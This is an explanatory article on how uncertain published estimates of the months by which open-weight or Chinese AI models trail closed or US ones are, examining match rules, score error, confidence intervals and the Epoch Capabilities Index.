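# How uncertain are estimates of the months between AI developers? Match rules, score noise and infrequent releases

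## What a lag in months measures

People often compare AI developers by how many months one group is behind another. This lag is the time between when one group reaches a given score on a measure of AI capability and when the other matches it. Most published lags compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. The other common comparison is between Chinese and US developers.

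Three estimates of the lag from 2026 range from about three to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months in hacking and related skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

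None of these figures has an error range in months, though an error of two months either way would change the meaning of any of them. The ends of AISI's range come from two kinds of test, and Epoch AI's published interval applies to the difference in scores rather than the time. Estimating the error in such a figure first requires defining what it measures.

### Two gaps from six scores

Suppose two groups of developers release six models in a year, and one test gives each model a score. The numbers are invented.

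| Date | Group | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Leader | A | 140 |
| 1 March | Follower | P | 136 |
| 1 May | Leader | B | 145 |
| 1 July | Follower | Q | 139 |
| 1 September | Leader | C | 150 |
| 1 November | Follower | R | 143 |

The leader is the group that is ahead, and the follower is the group whose lag we want to measure. A group's frontier is the best score any of its models has reached by a given date, so it rises in steps and never falls. If the follower's frontier were 143 and it released a cheap model in December that scored 138, its frontier would stay at 143.

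On 1 November the leader's frontier is 150 and the follower's is 143, so the score gap is 7 points. The lag is the time since the leader first had a model that scored at least 143. Model A scored only 140, but model B scored 145 on 1 May, so the lag is six months. On a chart of score against time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the two developers' stepped frontier lines and the lag is the horizontal distance.

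### The choices behind a lag

Anyone who repeats this with real models has to settle five things, and each of them can move the answer by months.

1. The score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists lags of four months on a general index, six to seven months on a cyber index and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. These come from different months of 2026, so the choice of test may not explain the whole spread.
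2. The two groups. Raschka's 93 days apply to the best open-weight model from any country, which was Chinese. For the best US open-weight model Raschka counted 177 days.
3. The match rule, meaning the condition under which a follower's score counts as equal to a leader's. The example above required a score at least as high. Epoch AI's four months rest on a looser rule, and Epoch AI gives six months for a strict one.
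4. The dates. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A follower that matched o3 has a lag almost four months longer by the first date than by the second. Both dates are public ones, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.
5. The averaging. A lag can describe a single day, or it can be the mean over several releases or over every day in a period. Epoch AI took every day from 1 January to 28 May, while Raschka's 93 days describe one day. The same model was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

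### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's four-month estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability that Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, and each is useful only for a while. For example, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older language test, so it can't distinguish between them. Measuring a lag requires placing the follower's newest model and the leader's older ones on the same scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

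Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale with a method close to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one unknown, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: its difficulty D, and a slope α that controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. (This α has nothing to do with the slope of a frontier, which comes up below.) The formula that ties them together is

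expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher, along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep curve, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallower curve.

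Fitting the scale means finding the values of C, D and α that together best match all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the fit can compare models with no test in common. The frontier rises steadily on this scale, and the method doesn't assume that rise, because the data contain no release dates.

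The scores alone don't determine the size of a point or the position of zero. If every capability and difficulty were doubled and every α halved, the formula would predict the same scores. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two have no error range by construction, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them. The choice of anchors makes a score of 150 meaningless on its own, but it doesn't affect a lag, because stretching the scale stretches both staircases equally in the vertical direction and doesn't change the horizontal distance between them.

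One feature of the index that matters more for lags is that a model's score can shift slightly even when the model has no new results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns of this, because the fit covers all the data jointly. In the data for Epoch AI's May estimate, the closed model GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. By September, their scores were 161.71 and 151.00. The gap between the two models, which were released three days apart in April, had grown by about three points.

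The ECI also reduces all abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A developer four months behind on the ECI could easily be two months behind at one kind of work and eight at another.

### Turning points into months

The slope of the leader's frontier is the rate at which it rises, in points per month. It allows a shortcut:

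lag ≈ score gap / slope

In the invented table, the leader gained 10 points in the eight months from January to September, or 1.25 a month. At that rate, the score gap of 7 points equals 5.6 months, which is close to the six months counted from the dates, though partly by luck. If the leader had improved smoothly instead of in steps, it would have reached 143 in the middle of March, and the lag in November would be 7.6 months. The count from the dates is 1.6 months shorter than that because model B overshot the mark by two points, and the estimate from the score gap is two months shorter because the leader's best score has not risen since September.

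For the real index, Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. All 13 are closed models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so the line's slope can serve as the leader's in a comparison with open-weight models. The line rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, so one ECI point corresponds to about 26 days.

Ho and colleagues use the same shortcut on their own scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. Dividing the spread by the yearly rise gives a little over four months, and they conclude that the laboratories were probably a few months apart.

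The slope is itself an estimate. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put it at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. A score gap of 8 points, the average that Epoch AI reported in May 2026, is 7.4 months at the low end of that interval and 5.3 at the high end. That is a spread of two months before any doubt about the scores themselves comes in. (Both ends are also well above Epoch AI's own four months for the same period, mostly because of its looser match rule.)

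A lag in months is the score gap divided by the frontier's rate of improvement, so it can change while the gap stays the same. Among models that do not reason step by step before they answer, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a gap of 8 points would be a lag of 16 months. When a lag gets shorter, the follower may have narrowed the score gap, or the leader may have sped up while the follower stayed the same number of points behind.

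### Looking back and looking ahead

All of the lags so far measure how long ago the leader first had what the follower has now. Readers often want to know instead when the follower will have what the leader has now.

In the invented table, that means asking when the follower will reach 150. It gained 7 points in the eight months from March to November and needs another 7, so at the same pace it will get there in July. By then model C will be ten months old, whereas the backward-looking lag on 1 November was six months.

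The two answers differ because they use different slopes. The backward-looking answer divides the score gap by the leader's slope, because it measures how long the leader took to cover that gap. The forward-looking answer divides it by the follower's future slope, which has to be forecast. The two agree only if both groups improve at the same steady rate. On 1 November, the dates show only that the follower's lag at a score of 150 is more than two months, because model C is two months old and nothing has matched it. Statisticians call such a value censored.

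AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders "preparation time" before attackers can get today's best hacking abilities in a model without safeguards. This uses a measure of past catch-up to estimate how long the next one will take. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in AISI's tests in April 2026, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Four to seven months is a sensible first guess at the time defenders have, but only if open-weight models can make the next jump as quickly as they made the last ones.

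### Three statistical terms

Every score depends partly on luck, and statisticians have standard ways to describe how much. A model that answers 80 out of 100 test questions correctly might get 77 or 84 on another 100 questions of the same kind.

The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For 80 correct answers out of 100 it is 4 percentage points.

A 90% confidence interval extends about 1.6 standard errors to either side of the result, which here gives a range of roughly 73% to 87%. The 90% means that if many researchers each drew their own 100 questions and built a range this way, about nine in ten of those ranges would contain the model's true score.

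The ECI is too complicated for a simple standard error formula, so the usual method is the bootstrap. In the example, a computer draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some questions come up more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score on this new set, then repeats the process hundreds of times. The spread of the results shows roughly how much the score depends on the particular questions. For its May estimate, Epoch AI redrew benchmark scores this way and refitted the entire index each time, which gave each model many possible scores. In September, it used 500 such refits to get a range for the slope.

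Epoch AI replaced this procedure with a Bayesian model in a report dated 4 November 2026 on its *Our latest work* page. The model directly produces a probability distribution for each capability, and Epoch AI now publishes the middle 90% of that distribution as a credible interval. Lags from before that date were calculated with the bootstrap.

Both methods account only for random error. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks, which would make these models look closer to the leader than they are. A bootstrap cannot detect such a bias, because it resamples the same inflated scores.

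## Counting a match by exact score or by a fixed margin

The simplest match rule compares two numbers. If the follower's model scores f and the leader's model scores L, the follower has matched it when

f ≥ L

Under this exact rule, a follower that falls one hundredth of a point short has no match. The obvious repair is a margin m, meaning a shortfall small enough to ignore:

f ≥ L − m

The exact rule is the fixed-margin rule with m = 0, so choosing between the two rules means choosing m. That choice can change a lag by more than three months, and so can the choice of where to start counting.

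### Which date to count from

Suppose the follower's best model matches one leader model but not the next. The count of months can start when the matched model came out. It can also start when the first better model came out, because until then the leader had nothing better than the follower has now. With a margin, "better" means better by more than m.

Counting from the matched model's release gives the age of the best leader model that the follower has caught up with. Counting from the first better model's release gives how long the leader has been ahead of the follower's present score. The invented table used the second count, so the lag of model R ran from the release of model B.

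The count from the matched model is always longer, by the time that model held the record. If the leader improved steadily between releases, it reached the follower's score somewhere between the two dates, so the lag that a smooth frontier would give falls between the two counts.

Counting from the matched model also gives a wrong lag when the follower pulls ahead. If the follower beats all of the leader's models, and the leader's best model is three months old, this count puts the follower three months behind. Counting from the first better model gives a lag of zero, because the leader has no better model, so it is the better default for measuring how far behind a follower is today. Counting from the matched model suits questions about one particular model, such as how long Chinese developers took to match GPT-4.

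### GLM-5.1 and 0.06 of a point

In the scores behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 fell 0.06 points short of GPT-5. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, had an ECI score of 149.94. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.00.

GLM-5.1 had therefore not matched GPT-5 by exact score. The highest closed-model record it had matched was o3-pro's, from June 2025. The table shows how the lag on 7 April changes as the margin grows.

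| Margin (ECI points) | Best closed record matched | Days since that model | Days since the first better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | o3-pro (148.13, 10 June 2025) | 301 | 243 |
| 0.06 to 0.26 | GPT-5 (150.00, 7 August 2025) | 243 | 182 |
| 0.27 to 3.50 | GPT-5 Pro (150.21, 7 October 2025) | 182 | 140 |
| 3.51 to 4.24 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, 18 November 2025) | 140 | 117 |
| 4.25 to 5.94 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19, 11 December 2025) | 117 | 61 |

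If the lag is counted from the first better model, the exact rule gives 243 days and a one-point margin gives 140. A margin of 0.06 points, the gap between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5, shortens the lag only to 182 days, because GPT-5 Pro came out between the two and scored slightly higher than GPT-5. A margin of 0.27 points shortens it to 140 days, where it stays until the margin reaches 3.51 points.

Margins of one point and three points give the same lag, while margins of 0.05 and 0.3 give lags that differ by more than three months. The lag depends much less on the size of the margin than on whether a leader's record falls just inside or just outside it.

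Most of the numbers in the last column reappear one row down in the second-to-last column, because the first better model in one row is the matched model in the next. A lag of 243 days could come from the exact rule with one date convention or from a small margin with the other, so a quoted lag needs to come with both its match rule and its date convention.

GLM-5.1 missed a match by 0.06 points, which is too small a gap to show which model is better. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07, more than 150 times as wide as that gap.

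### The same fall, thirteen days apart

The near miss looks less striking over a longer period. The best open-weight model before GLM-5.1 was Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.22. The Chinese company Moonshot released it on 27 January. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, came out on 20 April and scored 151.60.

Under the exact rule, GLM-5.1 made no difference to the lag, although it raised the open-weight frontier by 1.72 points. GPT-5 was the earliest closed model to score above that frontier both before and after GLM-5.1's release, so the lag went from 242 days on 6 April to 243 on 7 April. Kimi K2.6 then passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and the lag fell to 153 days instead of rising to 256.

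With a one-point margin, the whole fall in the lag happened on 7 April, when GLM-5.1 brought it down to 140 days. Kimi K2.6 did not change the lag 13 days later, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first model that was better by more than a point.

The estimate falls by 103 days under both rules, but a different model causes the fall in each case. The two estimates differ on only 13 of the 122 days from 27 January to 28 May, when Epoch AI's period ends. Averaged over all 122 days, they differ by 11 days.

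The match rule can therefore greatly change the estimate for a single day even when it hardly changes an average over several months. A margin that included more of the leader's records would shorten the lag on more of the days, and so change the average more.

### Epoch AI's estimate for the US and China

Epoch AI compared Chinese and US models using a one-point margin and data up to December 2025. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index in that period came from the United States.

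The calculation has three steps.

1. For each country, Epoch AI lists the models that had the highest score of any model from that country when they came out. It drops the first model on each list, LLaMA-65B for the US and Baichuan1-7B for China. The index data begin in January 2023, so these models were probably not at the true frontier.
2. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last time the leading US model was the same or worse. Two models count as the same if their scores are within one point.
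3. It repeats this for every day on which both countries have a model, and averages the results.

The maximum of 14 months comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 and which scores 125.76. The first Chinese model to come within a point of it was DeepSeek-V2, which scores 125.54 and came out on 7 May 2024, 420 days (just under 14 months) later.

DeepSeek-V2 fell 0.22 points short, so it does not count as a match under the exact rule. The next candidate, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, came out in June 2024 and fell 0.45 points short. The first Chinese model to score at least as high as GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released on 19 September 2024 with a score of 129.26. The exact rule therefore gives a gap of 555 days, or about 18 months. DeepSeek-V2's 0.22-point shortfall adds four and a half months to the estimate, although the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 are each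 at least ten points wide and overlap almost completely.

In this case the exact rule gives a more stable answer than the margin. When Epoch AI refitted the index for its May 2026 estimate, GPT-4's score moved to 125.96 and DeepSeek-V2's to 124.41. The shortfall grew to 1.55 points, which puts DeepSeek-V2 outside the margin. Under the margin rule, the first match is now Qwen2-72B, after 451 days, a month later than before. The exact rule still gives 555 days, because Qwen2.5-72B beats GPT-4 by more than three points in both versions of the index.

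Choosing a margin of one point rather than two can greatly change the measured lag, as with OpenAI's o3. It came out in April 2025 and scores 146.76 in the US–China data. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B that scores 145.26, which is 1.5 points lower, and by December no Chinese model had come meaningfully closer. With a two-point margin, Alibaba matched o3 in 100 days, but with a one-point margin o3 was still unmatched after eight months, so the lag was censored.

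The published range is hard to reproduce from the published scores. Epoch AI's description implies counting from the release of the first better model. Counted that way, the lag was almost 14 months just before DeepSeek-V2 came out, which fits the stated maximum. DeepSeek-V2 should then have cut the lag to 68 days, well below the stated minimum of four months. The 68 days run from 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, the next US record. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.57, which is 1.03 points above DeepSeek-V2 and so just outside the margin.

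Counting from the matched model doesn't work either, because the lag would then have kept growing from GPT-4's release until Qwen2.5-72B arrived, reaching 18 months, which is above the stated maximum. Anyone comparing the seven-month average with another estimate should recompute both from the scores, using the same match rule and date convention.

(The dates need checking too. One row of the data puts the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 in September 2024. A script that trusted it would have China overtaking every US model that month.)

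### What the margin changes

The exact rule has no setting that an analyst could adjust until the answer looked right, and any reader with a table of scores can check the result. It also treats the leader and the follower alike, since luck can make a slightly worse follower match the leader or a slightly better one miss.

A margin counts a follower that falls 0.9 points short as a match but doesn't penalize one that is 0.9 points ahead, even though both scores are equally uncertain. It can therefore shorten a lag or leave it unchanged, but never lengthen it. If the frontier rose smoothly, a margin of m would shorten every lag by m divided by the slope, or about 26 days per point for the ECI. Real frontiers rise in steps, so the same margin shortened the lag by 103 days for GLM-5.1 and didn't change it for Kimi K2.6.

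A little probability shows what the follower gets in return. Let d be the number of points by which the follower's model is truly worse than the leader's, and let s be the standard error of the measured difference between them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the scores show a match is

P(match) = Φ((m − d) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

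A follower exactly as good as the leader (d = 0) has a 50% chance of matching under the exact rule. A margin of one standard error raises that chance to 84%, and a margin of 1.6 standard errors to about 95%.

A follower that is truly worse than the leader by the full margin (d = m) has a 50% chance of matching. Without the margin, a follower equal to the leader would have that chance. A hundredth of a point can still decide the result at the new threshold, and a cluster of the leader's records can lie there as easily as at the old one.

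### A point does not always mean the same thing

A fixed margin gives a point the same weight everywhere on the scale, but on a test scored in percentages, a point is worth more near the top. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors.

The ARC-AGI curve in the previous section's example has an α of about 0.2. With that value in the ECI formula, going from 50% to 51% requires a gain of 0.2 ECI points, or about five days of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Going from 98% to 99% requires 3.4 ECI points, or about three months.

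A margin of one percentage point would therefore make little difference in the middle of such a test but be very generous near the top. This matters in practice because leaders and followers often both end up near the top of a popular benchmark. One remedy is to set the margin on the error rate, such as by counting a match when the follower makes at most 10% more errors than the leader. The follower could then make up to 2.2 errors per hundred questions if the leader makes 2, and up to 55 if the leader makes 50.

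An index such as the ECI avoids the ceiling, but the size of its points is a convention. Stretching the scale doesn't affect a lag measured by exact score, but it changes a lag measured with a fixed margin unless the analyst stretches the margin by the same factor. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, a margin of one point would equal almost two years of progress.

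### Choosing the margin

Epoch AI gives no reason for choosing one point. There are two sensible places to get a number from, and they answer different questions.

One is measurement error. If the scores of the two models have standard errors s₁ and s₂, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

For two models that each answer about 80 of 100 questions correctly, each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points and the difference has one of 5.7. A one-point margin hardly helps there: it raises an equal follower's chance of matching from 50% to 57%. Raising it to 95% takes a margin of about nine points, and a model that was truly nine points worse would then match half the time. If the errors call for a margin that large, the better solution is a longer test. (When both models answer the same questions, part of the error is usually common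 to both and cancels, so the margin can be smaller.)

Models that were scored more than once give a rough indication of the error in the ECI. In the data for an October 2025 estimate, which put open-weight models an average of three months behind closed ones, Epoch AI scored some models separately at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 scored 150.00 with medium effort and 148.45 with high effort. More effort normally helps, so a good part of this 1.55-point difference is probably error. A one-point margin therefore looks too small to absorb random error in the index.

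The other way to choose m is to use the smallest difference that matters in practice. Near the middle of the scale, one ECI point corresponds to about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML, the other benchmark in that example. A company that wants a cheaper model for routine work might not notice either difference. Someone assessing whether attackers can now carry out an operation that used to need a closed model might care about whether the follower can complete a single task, in which case a margin on a general index is the wrong measure.

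The margin should be large enough to cover most of the measurement error and small enough to leave out differences that matter. If it must be at least three points to cover the error, but users would notice a difference of two, no margin meets both conditions, and the scores are too imprecise to show whether the follower has caught up in a way that matters.

The analyst should set the margin before looking at the lags, because anyone who has seen the GLM-5.1 table can easily find a respectable argument for 0.2 points or for four. Researchers who test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one are supposed to set their margin before the trial for the same reason.

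A fixed margin also applies to every pair of models, even though some scores are much more precise than others. Rules based on statistical significance, covered in the next section, in effect set a separate margin for each pair.

### Reporting the lag for several margins

Since no single value of m is clearly right, the lag should be reported for several values. The table does this for the three open-weight models that set new records between late January and late April 2026, using scores from Epoch AI's May data and counting each lag from the first closed model with a better score. The −1 column applies a stricter rule, requiring the follower to beat the leader by a full point.

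| Open-weight model | Score | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (27 January) | 148.22 | 286 days | 173 | 173 | 70 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 (7 April) | 149.94 | 243 days | 243 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 (20 April) | 151.60 | 153 days | 153 | 153 | 130 | 74 |
| Mean | | 227 days | 190 | 155 | 113 | 95 |

The mean lag falls from about seven and a half months to about three as the match rule loosens by four points. Each extra point shortens it by 33 days on average, close to the 26 days that a smooth frontier would give. The lags in individual rows fall much less evenly, staying the same for a while and then dropping by weeks or months.

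The match rules also give different trends. By exact score, the lag was longer on GLM-5.1's release day than on Kimi K2.5's. With a one-point margin it was shorter, and with a two-point margin it had doubled. A claim that open-weight models were catching up or falling behind that spring needs to hold for more than one margin.

If lags are reported only at round margins, readers may not see how close a result is to changing. Kimi K2.5's 70-day lag at m = 2 depends on GPT-5 Pro, whose score is 1.99 points higher. With a margin of 1.9, the lag would be 112 days. It helps to report the margins at which the lag jumps as well as the lag at a few chosen margins. On its release day, for example, GLM-5.1 was 243 days behind by exact score, 182 days behind with a margin of 0.06 to 0.26 points, and 140 days behind with any margin from 0.27 to 3.50 points.

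## Counting a statistical tie as a match

An alternative to a fixed margin is to count a match whenever random error could explain the follower's lower score. This takes into account how precisely the two models have been measured. Epoch AI used rules of this kind for both of its estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Under these rules, the estimated lag depends on how much the models have been tested as well as how good they are.

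### Overlapping intervals

The crudest version of this rule counts a match if the two models' confidence intervals overlap. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, with a 90% interval from 147.55 to 157.07. The best closed model on its release day was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73, with an interval from 155.08 to 165.39. The intervals overlap by two points, so the lag would be zero under this rule, compared with 243 days by exact score.

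Between 27 January and 28 May, open-weight models were never more than 32 days behind under the overlap rule, and on about three days in four they were level with the best closed model. Yet their average score gap since January was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is the wrong test because it exaggerates the error in the difference between two scores. Suppose both scores have the same standard error and their errors are independent. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the intervals just touch when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference, however, is only √2 times that of one score, because the two errors often partly cancel. A difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 × √2) is therefore significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good models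 would differ by at least that much only 5% of the time. Between 2.8 and 3.9 standard errors, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant.

In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) note that data analysts often use this shortcut, and compare it with the standard test. Cumming (2008) gives a rule of thumb for correcting it in *Inference by eye*. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value (the chance that two equal models would score at least this far apart) is about 0.01. The intervals can overlap by about a quarter of one interval's full length before the p-value rises to 0.05.

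Epoch AI's intervals are lopsided, so the relevant distances are from GLM-5.1's score to the top of its interval (7.13 points) and from GPT-5.4 Pro's score to the bottom of its interval (2.65 points). They add up to 9.78 points, more than the 7.79 points between the scores, so the intervals overlap. Independent errors, however, combine as √(7.13² + 2.65²) = 7.61 points, slightly less than the 7.79-point gap. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead was therefore just large enough to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (one that considers only whether the leader is better).

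### Errors that all models share

The calculation above still treats the errors as independent. In an index they are not, because every refit changes the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which shifts the scores of all the models tested on them.

GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, yet the May data give it an interval from 146.38 to 157.62. Epoch AI therefore can't have fixed GPT-5 at 150 in every refit, and the interval probably includes movements of the whole scale. Other recent models have similar intervals. The interval extends 7.6 points above the score for GPT-5, 7.1 for GLM-5.1, and 7.7 for both Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. All four intervals extend 2.4 to 3.6 points below the score. The most likely explanation is that some refits stretch the top of the scale, which raises all these models' scores together.

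If a refit raises both the follower and the leader by five points, the difference between them stays the same. The overlap rule still treats that shared movement as uncertainty in the difference, and counts it twice, once in each interval.

The width of the intervals also depends on how the analyst fixes the scale. The interval for OpenAI's o3 was about ten points wide in the May data (144.19 to 154.26) but only about three points wide in Epoch AI's September data (145.34 to 148.51). More benchmark results may explain some of the change, but a different way of fixing the scale could explain much of it. Under an overlap rule, that choice could add months to the estimated lag without any model getting better or worse.

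### The paired bootstrap, step by step

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) presents Epoch AI's May estimate. The estimate avoids the problem of shared errors by comparing models only within the same refit.

1. A computer redraws the benchmark scores and refits the index many times, keeping each refit's scores together.
2. For a given follower and leader, it counts the refits in which the follower scores higher. If the follower wins at least 5% of them, it has matched the leader.
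3. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and finds the most recent date on which that model still matched the best closed model. The lag for that day is the time since that date.
4. It averages the 148 daily lags.

Six invented refits show why the pairing matters.

| Refit | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
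| 1 | 149.1 | 152.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 154.8 | 157.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 148.7 | 150.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 156.0 | 160.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 151.9 | 152.3 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 150.3 | 153.9 | 3.6 |

The follower's scores range from 148.7 to 156.0 and the leader's from 150.9 to 160.1, so the ranges overlap by about five points. Yet the follower scores below the leader in every refit. If the analyst compared every follower score with every leader score, the follower's would be higher in a quarter of the comparisons. For example, its 156.0 from refit 4 is higher than the leader's 150.9 from refit 3. This happens only when the two scores come from different refits, and so from different versions of the scale.

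The paired rule also improves on a fixed margin because its result does not depend on the size of an ECI point. Stretching the scale can't change which of two models scores higher.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the rule has a simple formula. With s as the standard error of the difference between the two scores, a follower that scores f matches a leader that scores L when

L − f ≤ 1.64 × s

Counting a statistical tie as a match is a fixed-margin rule with a separate margin for each pair of models. The margin is larger when the tests measure the difference between the two models less precisely.

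Epoch AI's newer Bayesian index allows the same comparison. Each draw from its probability distribution gives a capability for every model, so an analyst can count the draws in which the follower is ahead. Seen this way, a 5% threshold is generous, because a follower with a 6% probability of being better than the leader would count as having matched it.

### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI published an earlier estimate in October 2025. Both estimates count statistical ties as matches, but they differ in other ways.

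| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Match rule | Difference not statistically significant | Follower wins at least 5% of paired refits |
| Average taken over | Score levels | Days |
| Average lag | 3.5 months | 4 months |
| 90% interval for the lag | 1.1 to 5.3 months | None given |
| Average lag by exact score | None given | 6 months |
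| Average score gap (90% interval) | 7 points (0 to 14) | 8 points (7 to 11) |

The effect of the match rule is clearest in the May estimate, where requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score, instead of only a 5% share of wins, lengthens the average lag from four months to six. The scores, dates and models are the same in both cases.

Epoch AI's October average counts statistical ties as matches, and the interval around it, 1.1 to 5.3 months, does not include the uncertainty from that choice. Epoch AI did not publish an average based on exact scores, which could have fallen outside the interval.

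Counting a statistical tie as a match can remove a lag entirely. Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B on 23 July 2024. It scores 128.05 in the October data, almost two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Epoch AI rated the two as equal, so the measured gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September. By exact score, Llama 3.1-405B was at least 71 days behind on its release day, because GPT-4o, released in May, scored 0.37 points higher.

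The published scores also allow a rough estimate of the fixed margin equivalent to the May rule. Over the 122 days from 27 January, when Kimi K2.5 came out, the exact rule gives an average lag of 6.6 months, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure of six months, which also covers most of January. A fixed margin of 2.0 to 2.5 points reduces the average to 4.0 months, and a margin of 3 points to 3.5 months. If the paired rule worked like a margin of two or three points, the standard error of a typical difference was between one and two points.

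Counting ties as matches shortened the lag by only two months, much less than the separate intervals would suggest. An interval ten points wide corresponds to a standard error of about 3 points. If two such errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 4.3 points, and the margin for a tie would be 7 points. That equals six months of progress at the frontier, which would remove nearly the whole lag. The actual reduction was smaller, so most of the error in these scores is probably common to all models and cancels when they are compared.

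### Less testing, shorter lag

The main objection to the tie rule is that a test may find no difference between two models either because they are equally good or because it has too little data to tell them apart. The rule counts both cases as a match, so the less precisely an evaluator measures the follower, the shorter its estimated lag.

If s, the standard error of the difference, is 1 point, the margin is 1.6 points, and if s is 3 points, the margin is 4.9. On a frontier that rises smoothly by 14 points a year, the first margin shortens the estimated lag by 1.4 months and the second by 4.2. A follower that is six months behind would appear to be 4.6 months behind with the smaller standard error and 1.8 months behind with the larger one.

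The next table gives the chance that a follower counts as matching a leader that is truly better.

| True shortfall | In months of frontier progress | Chance of a match, s = 1 | Chance of a match, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 points | 1.7 | 36% | 84% |
| 4 points | 3.4 | 1% | 62% |
| 6 points | 5.1 | Almost 0% | 36% |

With a standard error of 3 points, even a follower four months behind is slightly more likely than not to count as level.

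For GLM-5.1 on its release day, a standard error of 1 point gives a lag of 140 days, and a standard error of 3 points gives 61 days. At 4.8 points, GLM-5.1 would tie with GPT-5.4 Pro and its lag would be zero. So if evaluators ran more tests on GLM-5.1 and its score stayed the same, its lag could rise from two months to more than four. Under this rule, more data tends to lengthen the lag as well as make the estimate more precise, whereas more data normally doesn't push an estimate in one direction.

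Precision varies this much in practice. In the May data, two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, have nearly the same score, at 144.94 and 144.61. But GLM-4.7's interval ends at 150.45, while Qwen3-Max's extends to 159.43, which is above the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, a model released seven months after Qwen3-Max. The part of Qwen3-Max's interval above its score is about twice as long as that of most recent models, so much of its error is probably specific to it and would not cancel in a paired comparison. The tie rule would probably credit Qwen3-Max with matching later US models than GLM-4.7 does, only because Qwen3-Max's score is less certain.

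The problem is likely to be worst for new models and narrow indexes. Epoch AI includes a model in the general index once it has four benchmark results. When the bootstrap redraws the data, a model with only four may keep just one or two of them, so its score can move a lot between refits. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives scores in mathematics or software engineering to models with as few as two benchmarks in the field. For a model with two, half of the redrawn sets contain one benchmark twice and omit the other.

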